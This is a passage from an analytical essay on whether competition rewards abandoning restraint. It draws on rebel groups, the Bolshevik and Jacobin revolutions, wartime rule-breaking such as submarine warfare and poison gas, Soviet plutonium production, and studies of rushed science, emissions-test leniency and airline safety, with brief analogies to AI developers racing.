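Some campaigners choose nonviolence only because they expect it to work, so it is not always a safety constraint. Their success shows that brutality is often the worse strategy, so a group that rules it out may be giving up less than it seems. But their success doesn't show that a movement can win when a constraint stops it from using violence it would otherwise choose.

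### How rebel groups respond to one another

The theory of "outbidding" holds that rebel groups competing for the same supporters use violence to prove they are the most committed. Conrad and Greene argue that competition should affect the kind of violence more than the amount, because a group can stand out by doing something more shocking than its rivals. This would be the kind of adaptation people fear among AI developers, with each competitor pushing the others further.

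Polo and Welsh (2024), in *Violent Competition and Terrorist Restraint*, found the opposite pattern when rebel groups were fighting one another. They studied 290 organisations that took part in civil wars and used terrorism between 1970 and 2018. For each year, they calculated what share of a group's terrorist attacks hit civilian targets, such as businesses and schools, rather than official ones, such as the police. Their model predicts a share of about 48 percent for a group that is attacking other rebels and 63 percent for one that is not.

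The difference was larger within a single group. ISIS was notorious for its cruelty, yet in Syria between 2013 and 2018 the predicted civilian share of its attacks fell from 60.2 percent to 15.6 percent in the districts and months in which it was fighting rival groups. Because these figures describe one organisation, cruel groups dying out can't explain the change.

Polo and Welsh offer two reasons. First, a group fighting both the government and other rebels needs more recruits, food and information, and civilians can withhold all of these or give them to a rival. Second, it has less need to show its strength through massacres, because it can do so by beating the rival in battle. In 2014, ISIS fought while also trying to run services such as electricity and health care in its strongholds. It still killed civilians, and its restraint was tactical.

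In *Tug of War*, Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco (2025) dispute that such findings count against outbidding. They fitted a model of two groups competing for public support to monthly data on Hamas and Fatah, the main Palestinian factions, from 1994 to 2018. They used the model to estimate how each faction would have behaved if it had expected no violence from the other.

Competition from Hamas made Fatah 34 percent more violent. But between 1994 and 2001, when Fatah was much more popular, competition from Fatah made Hamas 4 percent less violent. In the model, this is because Fatah's attacks did more to increase its popularity, so Hamas gained less from trying to keep up. The model also predicts that both groups become more violent if Hamas becomes more competitive, and less violent if Fatah does. If Fatah wants popular support more, for example, Hamas expects to lose and attacks less often, so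 Fatah has less need to respond.

The four percent effect is small and comes from one model of one rivalry, but it illustrates why the number of competitors is a poor guide to how they will behave. The size of the lead also matters, as does the slope of competitive pressure.

Restraint can also be a way of competing. Berlin (2023) gives the example of the Haganah, a Jewish armed organisation in British-ruled Palestine. It often avoided terrorist attacks, unlike its rivals Irgun and Lehi, and presented its restraint as the better path to a Jewish state. The Haganah became the core of Israel's army in 1948, and the new government forced Irgun to disband. Its restraint may have helped, but the Haganah was also by far the largest of the three and had the backing of the main Jewish institutions. These advantages probably made restraint easier for it than for a group struggling for attention.

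### The Bolsheviks and their socialist rivals

The Russian Revolution looks like a strong example of ruthlessness winning. After the tsar abdicated in March 1917, the Bolsheviks competed with two other socialist parties, the Mensheviks and the Socialist Revolutionaries (SRs), for the support of the same workers, soldiers and peasants, and the government had little authority. These conditions are close to Walter's, although the theory concerns religious movements.

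The Bolsheviks began 1917 as a small party. They grew partly because their rivals joined the Provisional Government, which kept Russia in the First World War and put off land reform until the country could elect a Constituent Assembly. The Bolsheviks promised peace and land at once. After General Kornilov's attempted military takeover failed in September, they won majorities in the Petrograd and Moscow soviets, the elected councils of workers and soldiers. Until then, they had gained more from popular promises and their rivals' mistakes than from brutality.

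In November 1917 the Bolsheviks overthrew the Provisional Government by force. The Mensheviks and most SRs walked out of the national congress of soviets in protest, leaving the Bolsheviks in control. In the elections to the Constituent Assembly later that month, the SRs won about 40 percent of the vote and the Bolsheviks about 24 percent. The assembly met once, in January 1918, before the Bolsheviks shut it down. They also set up a secret police force, closed opposition newspapers and expelled the Mensheviks and SRs from the central soviet institutions.

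Here, dropping a constraint probably did decide the result. If the Bolsheviks had accepted the election result, they would have had to share power or give it up. Their rivals had put off land reform until after that same election. This was selection by force, since the losing parties had little chance to recover at the next vote.

The SRs did fight, though, so a refusal to fight doesn't fully explain their defeat. In the summer of 1918 they set up a rival government in Samara and raised an army, but few peasants wanted to serve in it. That autumn they joined a broader anti-Bolshevik government in Siberia. In November, army officers overthrew that government and made Admiral Kolchak dictator, so the SRs had now lost to ruthless opponents on both sides of the civil war.

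Ruthlessness explains much less about the Bolsheviks' victory over Kolchak and the other White generals. The Whites also executed prisoners, and their soldiers massacred Jews. The Bolsheviks held central Russia, which had most of the population, the main arms factories and the centre of the railway network. Their enemies were scattered around the edges of the country and coordinated badly. Many peasants disliked the Bolsheviks for seizing their grain but feared that the Whites would bring back the landlords.

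The Bolsheviks were also better at building a state. They conscripted an army of several million and staffed it with tens of thousands of the tsar's former officers. This took both organisation and coercion, since they threatened to punish the families of officers who changed sides. It is impossible to say how much each contributed in such cases.

Coercion also provoked resistance. In 1921, sailors at the Kronstadt naval base, who had been among the Bolsheviks' strongest supporters, rebelled, and peasants were fighting a large uprising in Tambov province. The Bolsheviks crushed both revolts, but they also had to make a concession to the peasants, replacing grain seizures with a tax.

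### The Jacobins, who removed the moderates and then fell

The Jacobins of revolutionary France defeated their moderate rivals by similar methods and held power for little more than a year. By the spring of 1793, France was at war with much of Europe, a revolt had broken out in the west, and bread was expensive in Paris. In the National Convention, the elected assembly, the radical Jacobins were competing with the more moderate Girondins. On 2 June, armed Parisians surrounded the Convention and forced it to order the arrest of 29 Girondin deputies. Many later died on the guillotine.

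As with the Bolsheviks, the side willing to use force against elected opponents won. The Girondins had support in the provinces, but the Jacobins' allies controlled the streets around the assembly. The military crisis also gave other deputies a reason to accept emergency rule. Over the following year, courts sentenced about 17,000 people to death, and many more died in prison or without a trial. The government, led by the Committee of Public Safety, raised a huge conscript army and began to win the war.

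In the spring of 1794, the Committee turned on its own side. It executed a group of radicals who had led much of the popular movement in Paris, and then Georges Danton and others who wanted to relax the Terror. A law passed in June denied defendants a lawyer. On 26 July, Maximilien Robespierre, the Committee's best-known member, told the Convention that it had traitors among its members but refused to name them. The deputies voted to arrest him the next day, and he and 21 allies were guillotined on 28 July.

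The Terror had been most useful to the Committee while it threatened people other than the deputies whose votes the Committee needed. Once any deputy might be next, the deputies had a strong reason to remove the Committee. The army's victory at Fleurus in late June had also made emergency rule harder to justify. When Robespierre's allies called on Paris for help, too few people turned out and stayed, perhaps because the government had executed popular leaders and limited wages.

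The coalition that overthrew Robespierre included moderates, but also people as ruthless as his own faction. Joseph Fouché and Jean-Lambert Tallien, who helped to organise his fall, had overseen executions in Lyon and Bordeaux and feared punishment themselves. Better organisation might not have saved Robespierre, but the Bolsheviks had their own army, police and disciplined party, while the Committee governed through an assembly that could vote it out. The Bolsheviks also did not kill their own leaders on a large scale until the 1930s.

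### Regimes that die young or last

*Revolution and Dictatorship* (2022), by the political scientists Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way, explains why some revolutionary governments since 1900 have lasted so long. Governments that try to quickly transform society make powerful enemies at home and abroad, and often end up in a war, which many could easily lose. The Hungarian communists who took power in 1919 lasted 133 days. Cambodia's Khmer Rouge provoked Vietnam, which invaded and overthrew them within four years of their taking power.

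A government that survives the war comes out stronger. The shared danger holds its leaders together, it has built a loyal army and police force, and it has destroyed the organisations that could have challenged it. The Soviet Union, for example, lasted until 1991. Levitsky and Way contrast these cases with more cautious revolutionary governments, which provoke less resistance at first but never build the same unity or repressive power, and tend to be less stable later.

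This theory covers radical policies and war, so it doesn't isolate the effect of brutality. It does suggest that radicalism, like the gamble in the earlier winner-take-all models, makes both very bad and very good results more likely. Some radical regimes have survived for a long time, but radicalism could still lead to poor results on average.

Famous cases are misleading because they tend to be movements that stayed in power for a long time. Suppose that 100 ruthless movements and 100 restrained ones try to take power. Fifteen of the ruthless movements succeed, and ten of those are still in power thirty years later. Thirty of the restrained movements succeed, but only three last as long, because the others share power or lose elections. A historian who studied only the long-lived governments would find that ten out of thirteen were ruthless, even though ruthlessness had halved a movement's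 chance of taking power.

A restrained movement that brings democracy to a country and then loses an election may have achieved everything it wanted, unless it aimed to stay in power. Chenoweth and Stephan would count its campaign as a success, but a study of durable regimes would not include it.

### What makes ruthlessness pay

As a rough pattern, ruthlessness works when a group can permanently remove a rival before supporters have time to react. The Bolsheviks and the Jacobins both did this to elected opponents at times when existing institutions could not protect them. Ruthlessness works badly when a group needs help from people who can still leave. This is why independence movements have reason to worry about foreign opinion, ISIS became more selective when fighting its rivals, and violence can shrink a protest movement.

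War and collapsing institutions make the first situation more likely. They also make organisation more valuable, which is one reason ruthless winners are often well organised too. But a company competing under a working legal system can't close a rival's offices by force, and its staff and customers can usually go elsewhere, so it would lack most of the advantages the Bolsheviks had over the SRs. The comparison would be closer if a company or government gained enough power from AI to ignore the law, or if states began to treat the race as a war.

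In the invented example, restrained movements are more likely to succeed, but most of the survivors thirty years later are ruthless. Someone deciding how to run a movement would therefore have reason to choose restraint, while someone worried about who will eventually be in charge would still have reason for concern. Competition can produce ruthless rulers even when ruthlessness usually loses, provided that the few who win with it can prevent anyone from replacing them.

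## Wars between states: whether breaking the rules brings victory

Rebels and revolutionaries mostly set their own limits, but states have signed treaties that limit how they fight. The Hague Conventions of 1899 and 1907 and the Geneva Conventions of 1949 restrict which weapons armies may use and how they may treat prisoners and civilians. Governments that break these rules often leave memoranda and minutes, so historians can see why they did it, but it is harder to tell whether it helped them win.

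### When states attack civilians

Downes (2006), in *Desperate Times, Desperate Measures*, traces deliberate attacks on civilians to two situations. In a long war of attrition, a government becomes desperate to win and to save its own soldiers' lives, and starts to see starving or bombing the enemy's population as a way to do both. In a war of conquest, a government that means to keep the territory it takes may see the people living there as a future threat, and kill them or drive them out. Downes's data cover wars between states from 1816 to 2003.

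A government that began the war with some restraint adapts out of desperation, giving up that restraint as its losses mount. A government seeking conquest may have planned the killing from the start, so its conduct need not change.

In a later book, *Targeting Civilians in War* (2008), Downes found that democracies were especially likely to attack civilians when desperate. American-led forces killed civilians in the 1991 Gulf War and the 2003 invasion of Iraq, but did not deliberately target them. Downes attributes this restraint to quick victories over much weaker armies, and is unsure it would survive a war against a stronger opponent. The rule against targeting civilians barely constrained the Americans in either war, because they could win easily while following it.

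### Whether treaties restrain them

Treaties seem to do little to protect civilians. Valentino, Huth and Croco (2006), in *Covenants Without the Sword*, examined every war between states from 1900 to 2003. They found no evidence that countries that had signed the Hague or Geneva Conventions deliberately killed fewer civilians than countries that had not, even when the signatories were democracies or both sides had signed. Governments tended to kill enemy civilians when they expected this to force an early surrender or disrupt war production. A country's form of government made no difference on average, which is compatible with Downes's finding if democracies kill more civilians than other states only when desperate.

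Morrow (2007), in *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?*, is more hopeful. He treats the laws of war as agreements that each side follows because the other will retaliate against violations. This reciprocity was stronger when both sides had ratified the relevant treaty. Democracies were more likely to comply if they had ratified, but other governments were not. Morrow regards ratification as a signal that a democracy already intends to comply, so the treaty itself may not be what makes democracies behave better.

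Morrow studied many kinds of rule and found that armies kept some much better than others. His later book, *Order within anarchy* (2014), connects the difference to how much scope individuals have to break each rule. A soldier can shoot a prisoner without orders, but can't launch a gas attack alone. Reciprocity also requires a victim who can retaliate. An army occupying enemy towns has little reason to fear for its own towns, which may be why Valentino and colleagues found so little benefit for civilians.

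The book also reports that violations tend to come early in a war, which seems to conflict with the idea that desperation causes them. But Morrow counts breaches of many rules, including small ones, while Downes explains campaigns against civilians, and those aimed at conquest can begin in the first week.

Retaliation can also come after the war, in court. In 1942, Japan passed a law allowing the execution of captured airmen who had bombed the country. *The Laws of War as an International Institution* (Morrow 2009) describes the later trial of officers accused of murdering prisoners of war. One of them, Colonel Sato, testified that the law aimed to prevent further raids, partly by frightening American mothers into starting an anti-war movement. The raids continued, and in 1948 a military commission convicted Sato and 24 other officers of murder. The trial was possible only because Japan had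 lost. The threat of a trial is therefore a weaker deterrent for leaders who expect to win, and it may not deter those who think breaking the rules is their only chance of winning.

### Whether attacking civilians works

Killing or expelling people to keep their land is more dependable than killing them to make their government surrender, because the government can refuse to give in. In the Balkan Wars of 1912 and 1913, Serbia and Greece drove many Muslims out of territory they took from the Ottoman Empire, and kept most of the land. German bombing killed more than 40,000 British civilians in 1940 and 1941, but Britain fought on. Japan surrendered within days of two atomic bombings that killed more than 100,000 people, but the Soviet Union declared war on it in the same week, and historians still disagree about whether the bombs or the Soviet declaration mattered more.

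Comparing the records of states that did and didn't attack civilians can mislead in either direction. Only a state with bombers or an army on enemy soil can kill civilians in large numbers. Such states tend to be strong and so more likely to win anyway, which makes brutality look more useful than it is. But states also attack civilians out of desperation, when they are already likely to lose, and this makes brutality look less useful than it is. The same may be true of rebel groups that turn to terrorism.

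Suppose 100 states each go to war with an equally strong opponent. Bad luck early in the war leaves 50 of them with a 20 percent chance of winning. These states begin attacking civilians, which raises their chance to 30 percent. The other 50 have an 80 percent chance and keep to the rules. On average, the rule-breakers win 15 wars and the others win 40, so attacking civilians appears to hurt a state's chances even though it improved them. Controlling for initial strength would not correct this mistake, because all 100 states started out evenly matched with their opponents.

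Valentino et al. and Downes largely avoid this problem because they ask why governments attack civilians, and a state's desperation is part of their answer.

*How the Weak Win Wars* (Arreguín-Toft, 2005) deals with part of the problem by comparing wars in which one side was much stronger than the other, leaving out the few in which the balance of forces shifted dramatically. This keeps relative strength roughly constant, but armies still don't choose their methods at random, and one may burn villages because ordinary fighting has already failed.

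Arreguín-Toft argues that the stronger side usually wins when both sides use the same kind of strategy, and that the weaker side does better when their strategies differ. A direct strategy attacks the enemy's armed forces, while an indirect one, such as guerrilla warfare, wears down the enemy's will to fight. He classes "barbarism", his term for deliberate violence against noncombatants, as indirect. This implies that it should serve a strong army better against guerrillas than against a country defending itself with regular forces.

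In the Boer War of 1899 to 1902, Britain burned the farms that fed the Boer guerrillas and put their families in camps, where more than 25,000 people died, most of them children. The Boers surrendered, but Britain had not broken their political power. Within eight years one of their generals was prime minister of a united South Africa.

Brutality has not been enough to keep strong states winning. According to *How the Weak Win Wars*, the weaker side won 12 percent of unequal wars between 1800 and 1849, and 51 percent between 1950 and 1999. The Soviet Union fought a brutal war in Afghanistan for ten years and lost.

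These comparisons leave much doubt about whether breaking the rules makes victory more or less likely. A case in which the leaders wrote down what they expected to gain can help.

### Germany's decision of January 1917

The law of naval war required a warship to stop and search a merchant ship and see its crew to safety before sinking it. A submarine that surfaced to do this was vulnerable to guns and ramming, and Britain added to the danger by disguising armed ships as harmless ones. Germany tried sinking ships without warning in 1915 and again in 1916. *Submarines and Prize Law*, from 1914-1918-online, recounts that Germany backed down both times after American threats. Germany held back more from fear of the United States than from concern for sailors, so its restraint was at most partly a safety constraint.

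By the end of 1916, Germany faced enemies with more people and more money, and a British blockade was cutting off its food. In *Unrestricted Submarine Warfare* (Holtzendorff, 1916), a secret memorandum dated 22 December, the chief of the German naval staff proposed sinking without warning every ship that approached Britain. He estimated that Britain depended on 10.75 million tons of shipping, and compared five months of submarine warfare with and without the rules.

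| | Keeping the rules | Breaking them |
|---|---|---|
| Ships sunk in five months | 2.0 million tons | 3.0 million tons |
| Neutral ships frightened away | None counted | About 1.2 million tons |
| Share of Britain's shipping lost | About 18% | 39% |

More than half of the expected gain from breaking the rules was to come from scaring neutral ships away, and the rest from sinking more ships. The admiral therefore wanted the campaign to begin the moment Germany announced it, to cause as much panic as possible. He promised that Britain would ask for peace within five months.

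He also accepted that the campaign would probably bring the United States into the war, but he thought this would make little difference, because there would be too few ships to carry American troops to Europe and American money could not replace sunken ones. He expected only mutual exhaustion without the campaign, and he called it Germany's last opportunity. The notes to another translation of Holtzendorff's memorandum quote Field Marshal Hindenburg, the head of the army, as saying on 8 January 1917, "The situation cannot get any worse." This closely resembles the desperation that Downes describes.

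Some German officials had doubts. Karl Helfferich, the vice-chancellor, had repeatedly challenged the navy's statistics. The chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, had been encouraging President Woodrow Wilson to arrange peace talks. But according to the German parliamentary inquiry of 1920, reprinted in Gay's *Germany Unleashes the U-Boats* (2026), the military leaders agreed on 8 January to seek a new chancellor if Bethmann Hollweg would not cooperate. The next day, he offered no opposition. On 31 January he told a parliamentary committee that he believed America would enter the war (Patterson, *Aftermath*).

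The threat of selection inside the government led cautious officials to adapt. The chancellor kept his post by going along with a decision he had long resisted, and Helfferich considered resigning but stayed. A list of who held office would therefore not show that the cautious side had lost.

From February to June 1917, German submarines sank about 3.26 million tons of shipping by Germany's count, slightly more than the German navy had forecast. In April, Admiral Jellicoe, the head of the Royal Navy, told an American admiral that Germany would win unless Britain could stop the losses soon, but Britain did not ask for peace.

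Herwig's *Total Rhetoric, Limited War* (2000) explains why hitting the target was not enough. The navy's experts had assumed that Britain would go on eating, farming and shipping much as before. Instead, the British mixed other flours into their bread, which saved about thirteen weeks' supply of wheat flour, and ploughed up grassland to grow more food. They also gave grain priority over other cargo, and four ships could carry the 15,000 tons Britain needed each day.

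Britain also began sending merchant ships in convoys with armed escorts. Convoys were harder to find and much more dangerous to attack, although the German navy had dismissed the idea, expecting a group of ships to be an easier target. Chemins de mémoire's *1917* puts losses at 0.2 percent of ships in convoy, compared with 7 percent of those sailing alone.

This mistake matters in any contest where breaking a constraint brings a quick advantage. Dafoe's measure of competitive pressure holds everyone else's investment fixed, and the admiral made much the same assumption. He was right about what German submarines could do but misjudged how Britain and neutral countries would respond.

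Germany also had too few submarines for the campaign. A 1914 study by one of its officers had called for at least 222. In 1917, an average of 32 were on patrol in the North Sea, the Channel and the waters around Britain. A campaign with several times as many might have succeeded before Britain adapted, so Germany's failure doesn't prove the method could never have worked.

The United States declared war on 6 April 1917. The German navy was right that American soldiers would be slow to arrive, and only 225,000 were in France by the end of the year. But it had expected the war to be over by then. By the summer of 1918, half a million Americans were in the front lines, and 10,000 more were arriving each day. American credit, which the memorandum had dismissed, helped Britain keep fighting.

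Events in Russia make the decision look even worse. The tsar fell in March 1917, six weeks after the campaign began, and Russia soon collapsed. If Germany had waited, it might have faced Britain and France without also fighting Russia or the United States. Its leaders could not have known this when they made the decision in January. Germany might also have lost a longer war anyway, so it is impossible to say how much the campaign reduced its chances.

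Britain also made civilians suffer. Germany's health office attributed 730,000 deaths to the British blockade, parts of which Germany considered illegal. But Britain faced much milder consequences than Germany did. Its surface ships could stop a neutral vessel and send it into port without drowning anyone, so neutral countries lost trade, and the United States never seriously challenged the policy. German torpedoes killed neutral citizens, including Americans, and the United States could join the other side. The damage to Germany's own position depended less on the total harm its breach did than on who suffered it.

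### Poison gas

Germany also made the first large attack with lethal gas. On 22 April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, its troops released chlorine from cylinders and opened a gap of several miles in the Allied line. The Hague rules banned shells designed to spread such gases, but Germany argued that cylinders were not shells. Its commanders had treated the attack mainly as an experiment and had too few reserves to exploit the gap.

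The advantage did not last. Allied soldiers had simple masks within weeks, and Britain released its own chlorine in September. Winds on the Western Front usually blew towards the German lines, which helped the Allies. When Germany introduced mustard gas in 1917, its enemies took about a year to produce their own in quantity. By the end of the war, gas had killed roughly 90,000 people, about one in every hundred soldiers who died, but it had not decided the outcome. Both sides had to fight in masks, and neither was better off than if nobody had used gas.

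Submarines and gas failed for different reasons. Britain did not need to sink neutral ships in reply, because it could defeat the submarines with convoys and gain a powerful ally. Gas failed because both sides ended up breaking the rule against it.

Restraint returned in the Second World War, when Germany and Britain both held large stocks of gas but neither used it in battle against the other. The Nazi government murdered defenceless prisoners with gas on an enormous scale, so conscience doesn't explain its restraint on the battlefield. Better explanations are fear of retaliation, as Morrow's theory would suggest, and the difficulty of using gas in a fast-moving war.

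Gas remained useful against an enemy that could not retaliate. Italy broke the rule in 1935 and 1936 by using mustard gas against Ethiopia, which had no means of punishing it, and won the war. Italy had far more aircraft and artillery, so it would probably have won without gas.

### Plutonium at any cost

States also race to build weapons in peacetime, when there is no battle to decide who wins. After the United States dropped atomic bombs on Japan in 1945, the Soviet Union hurried to build its own. It made the plutonium at Mayak, a secret complex in the southern Urals. Construction started in 1946, the first reactor was running by June 1948, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949.

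Medvedev, in *Stalin and the Atomic Gulag*, writes that the Soviet atomic projects had absolute priority. At one point in 1948, 45,000 prisoners, soldiers and other builders were working on the site. The historian Kate Brown describes managers who cut corners on training, buildings and radiation checks as they rushed to end the American atomic monopoly. Security officials kept workers ignorant of the dangers of the materials they handled. Scientists also knew less about radiation then, so not every exposure resulted from a decision to drop a constraint. But the Soviet Union had adopted radiation safety rules in 1948.

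Until 1953, the average worker in the main plants received an external dose of around 200 milligrays or more a year, according to *Mortality of populations potentially exposed to ionising radiation* (Deltour, Tretyakov and colleagues, 2015). That is about ten times the usual limit for nuclear workers today. Many also breathed in plutonium, because the plant had no personal respirators in its first decade.

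The plant put its liquid waste into the Techa River. Standring, Dowdall and Strand (2009), in *Overview of Dose Assessment Developments and the Health of Riverside Residents*, report that 41 villages with 23,500 people lay downstream. The authorities relocated about 7,500 of them between 1953 and 1961, after they had received most of their radiation dose. In 1957 a waste tank exploded and contaminated an area where 270,000 people lived.

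The effects on health are harder to measure than the doses. Deltour and colleagues found that between 1998 and 2010, workers from the main plants had lower death rates than Russians in general. But they had been healthy enough to be hired and lived in a city with better housing and pay than most, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effects of radiation. According to *The effects of chronic diseases on plutonium urinary excretion in former workers*, studies that compare workers by dose find more cancers of the lung, liver and bone at higher doses.

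None of this stopped the programme. About 98 percent of the radioactivity entered the river between December 1949 and November 1951, after the Soviet Union had tested its bomb. The race continued after the monopoly ended because the government now wanted a large arsenal. In an interview in *Yevgeny Ilyich Mikerin*, an industry veteran recalls that officials considered closing the dirtiest plant, but the government rebuilt it and greatly increased production. Mayak made plutonium for weapons until 1987.

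In the earlier example of Ash and Elm, accidents could make skipping safety a losing strategy if they disqualified the company that caused them. Mayak had accidents but was not disqualified. The prisoners, villagers and workers who bore most of the harm had no say in how fast the plant ran. Prisoners could not leave, villagers often did not know what was in the river, and the state could replace workers. Selection cannot remove a reckless competitor if the damage it causes does not affect anything it needs to continue. An AI developer's position would be similar if its failures hurt the public but left its computing power, staff and income intact.

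This doesn't mean that recklessness won the race. The United States had produced plutonium at Hanford, in Washington State, four years earlier. Hanford polluted its surroundings too, but *Correction of confidence intervals in excess relative risk models* reports that Mayak's workers received substantially larger doses. The Soviet programme also had help unrelated to cutting corners, including secrets from spies inside the American project. Most of the uranium in its first reactor came from stocks captured in Germany and from mines in Germany and Czechoslovakia. Some of the haste may have gained very little time, and the Soviet Union could tolerate it because other people bore the harm.

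## Companies and scientists: competition, quality and safety in other fields

Companies and scientists compete for customers, money and credit, mostly under laws that can punish them. They far outnumber warring states, and some leave detailed records of every piece of work. Researchers can therefore measure how competition affects the care they take much more precisely than historians can for wars or revolutions.

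### Rushing to publish protein structures

Structural biologists work out the shapes of proteins and other large biological molecules. They often grow a crystal of the protein, fire X-rays at it and fit a three-dimensional model to the resulting pattern. The first team to publish a structure gets most of the credit, so a team that spends a few more months improving its model risks losing that credit to a rival.

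Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, studied 20,434 structures from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive, each the first of its kind. They used these measures:

- Potential was the number of citations a structure could expect, predicted from what scientists knew before they started, such as the type of protein and how many papers already discussed it.
- Competition meant that a second team had already submitted a near-identical structure when the first team's became public.
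- Speed was the time from collecting the X-ray data to submitting the finished structure. This leaves out growing the crystal, which can take longest.
- Quality combined three standard scores: how much detail the X-ray data contained, how well the model fitted data set aside for checking, and how many parts of the protein chain bent at implausible angles.

They compared structures at the 90th percentile of potential with those at the 10th. About 10 percent of the high-potential structures were in a race, compared with 6 percent of the low-potential ones. Scientists finished the high-potential structures two and a half months sooner, and the quality of those structures was 0.7 standard deviations lower. If quality follows a bell curve, a random high-potential structure would be worse than a random low-potential one about two times in three.

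Most of the effect looks like adaptation rather than selective entry, in which careless scientists prefer glamorous projects. When Hill and Stein compared projects led by the same scientist, a quality gap of about 0.5 standard deviations remained. However, the difference in speed was smaller in this comparison and no longer statistically significant.

Important proteins might also be harder to work on, but adjusting for the size of the molecule reduced the quality gap by only about a tenth. A better test comes from structural-genomics groups, publicly funded teams whose job is to map as many proteins as possible. They have less reason to care about being first, and most of their structures never appear in a journal.

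| | Other laboratories | Structural-genomics groups |
|---|---|---|
| Structures that led to a published paper | 83% | 19% |
| Time spent on high-potential structures, compared with low | 2.5 months less | 1.8 months more |
| Quality of high-potential structures, compared with low | 0.7 standard deviations lower | 0.3 standard deviations lower |

The two kinds of team did work of similar quality on unimportant proteins. Quality fell for both as the proteins became more important, but it fell by about 0.4 standard deviations less for the structural-genomics groups. Hill and Stein attribute this difference to competition. They consider the estimate cautious because the structural-genomics groups may also have felt some pressure to publish.

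In an experiment, they also asked 309 structural biologists how they would finish an imaginary project. Those who read that another team was probably doing the same work expected to take 11 months, while those who read that they were probably alone expected 17. A score based on six kinds of check, such as repeating the key experiments, was only 3.4 percent lower in the first group. Either the scientists expected to save most of the time in other ways, or they did not like to admit that they would skip checks.

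These effects didn't require a large reward for coming first. Hill and Stein (2023), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found that teams that lost a race were only 2.6 percent less likely to publish their work, though the winners got more attention. The archive publicly scores the quality of every structure, but this didn't help much because a team that rushed out a poor one still got the credit for being first.

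Later teams closed about three-quarters of the gap between the rushed work and what Hill and Stein would expect without competition, judging by the best version of each structure eventually submitted. These improvements usually required new experiments, which have cost an estimated \$1.5 billion to \$8.8 billion in total since 1971. That is a large waste, but a poor structure can stay in an archive until somebody replaces it, whereas pollution and crashes can't be corrected that way.

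### When customers want the rule broken

Many American states require emissions tests for cars and license private garages to do them. A driver whose car pollutes too much usually wants it to pass anyway. The garage wants the driver to come back for repairs, which gives it a reason to pass the car even though other people will breathe the exhaust.

Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, analysed 28 million vehicle emissions tests at 11,423 garages in New York State. Each extra rival within 0.2 miles raised a garage's pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points. Only 7 percent of cars failed, so this is roughly one extra pass for every 80 cars that would otherwise have failed. The first rival had about three times the average effect.

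Cleaner cars in crowded neighbourhoods could produce the same pattern, so Bennett and colleagues looked for signs of cheating:

- Garages that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, and so had no customers to lose, did not become more lenient when they had more neighbours.
- Competition raised the pass rate for cars built before 2001, whose tests were easier to manipulate, but had almost no effect on newer ones.
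- Competition also had little effect on luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to switch garages.

Something else about these neighbourhoods could still have produced the competition, and Bennett and colleagues don't claim to have proved that competition caused the leniency. But their evidence closely fits the garages' incentives. A driver whose car failed was 11 percent less likely to return the following year. Because the state fixed the price of a test, a strict garage couldn't win customers back with a discount, unlike the companies in Dewatripont and Tirole's irrelevance result.

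New garages responded to each extra rival about four times as strongly as established ones. With no rivals nearby, new garages were stricter than established ones, and by the study's estimates they were more lenient only when they had at least five rivals, so Bennett and colleagues are only partly right to describe them as leading the race to the bottom. About three-quarters of new garages stopped testing within two years. Selection could therefore have been strong, but the study measured how garages behaved, not whether the strict ones were more likely to close.

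The small effect in New York may reflect how much competition there already was. In Chile, the government decides how many companies may test cars in each area, and about half of the areas have only one. *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets* (Barahona, Montero and Skorin, 2026) found that when a new company entered, the share of older cars that failed the emissions test at existing stations fell from about 10 to 5 percent. The effect was largest where a company lost its monopoly, and additional competitors had little further effect.

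Pass rates began to rise at least six months before the new company opened. The existing stations knew it was coming and were apparently building a reputation for easy passes. Similarly, the expectation of competition was enough to make Anthropic change its pledge before any rival had forced it to pause.

Air pollution near the affected areas rose by about 20 percent. Growth in traffic may explain some of this, since the government mostly added companies where the number of vehicles was growing. The stations also passed more cars on their safety tests, but Barahona and colleagues found no increase in road accidents. One explanation they offer is that drivers notice bad brakes and either repair them or drive more carefully. Drivers have a much stronger reason to deal with a fault that could kill them than with smoke that harms everyone a little.

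Strict rules did not end lenient inspections. New York audited every garage in 2010, revoking 66 licences and suspending 109, but the leniency continued. When a state tightened its emissions limits, Pierce and Snyder's *Discretion and manipulation by experts* found that more than half of the cars newly at risk of failing passed immediately. Sweden designed its inspection market to discourage cheating, but Habte and Holm's *Competition Makes Inspectors More Lenient* (2022) still found that competition increased leniency, using data from 22.5 million tests.

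Carmakers have cheated too. Volkswagen installed devices that detected laboratory emissions tests and changed how the car behaved during them. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes research that linked fiercer competition among carmakers to more cheating on emissions.

Barahona and colleagues suggest having testing companies bid against each other for the sole right to operate in each area, so that drivers couldn't go elsewhere for an easy pass. This arrangement is practical for a simple service whose price the government can set. A single AI developer would be much harder to control or replace, and its monopoly would create other dangers.

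### When customers want the rule kept

Airline passengers and crew want their airline to follow the safety rules because a crash would endanger them. An airline that has a crash may also lose aircraft, bookings and cheap insurance. Because much of the harm falls on the airline, its crew and its passengers, competition should put less pressure on airline safety than on emissions testing.

But passengers know far less than an airline does about how well it maintains its planes. An airline close to bankruptcy also has less to lose from a crash, because its owners can't lose more than they have invested. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, tested whether financial trouble makes airlines less safe, using the records of 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986. Airlines that earned lower profits one year tended to have more accidents the next, particularly if they were small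 or medium-sized. Comparing accidents with the previous year's profits makes it less likely that the accidents caused the low profits.

Airline accidents are so rare that a link between profits and safety is hard to establish. The airlines in Rose's data averaged 1.3 accidents a year, most of them not fatal, and earlier studies with less data had found little connection between accidents and profits. Later studies have reached different conclusions about whether more profitable airlines are safer.

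Peter Madsen, a management researcher, thought this might be because the relationship was not a straight line. He studied 133 American airlines between 1990 and 2007. According to a summary by BYU, where he teaches, accidents were most likely when an airline was very close to its profit target. The chance of an accident was 7 percent lower for each 10 percent by which an airline missed or beat that target. Airlines doing much worse than usual were therefore safer than those nearly on target, which is difficult to reconcile with a simple reading of Rose's result.

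Madsen's finding is similar to what the slope of competitive pressure would predict. A small saving on safety can determine whether an airline reaches its target when it is already close, but has little effect when the airline is far above or below it. However, each airline's target was based on its own recent performance, not on its competitors'.

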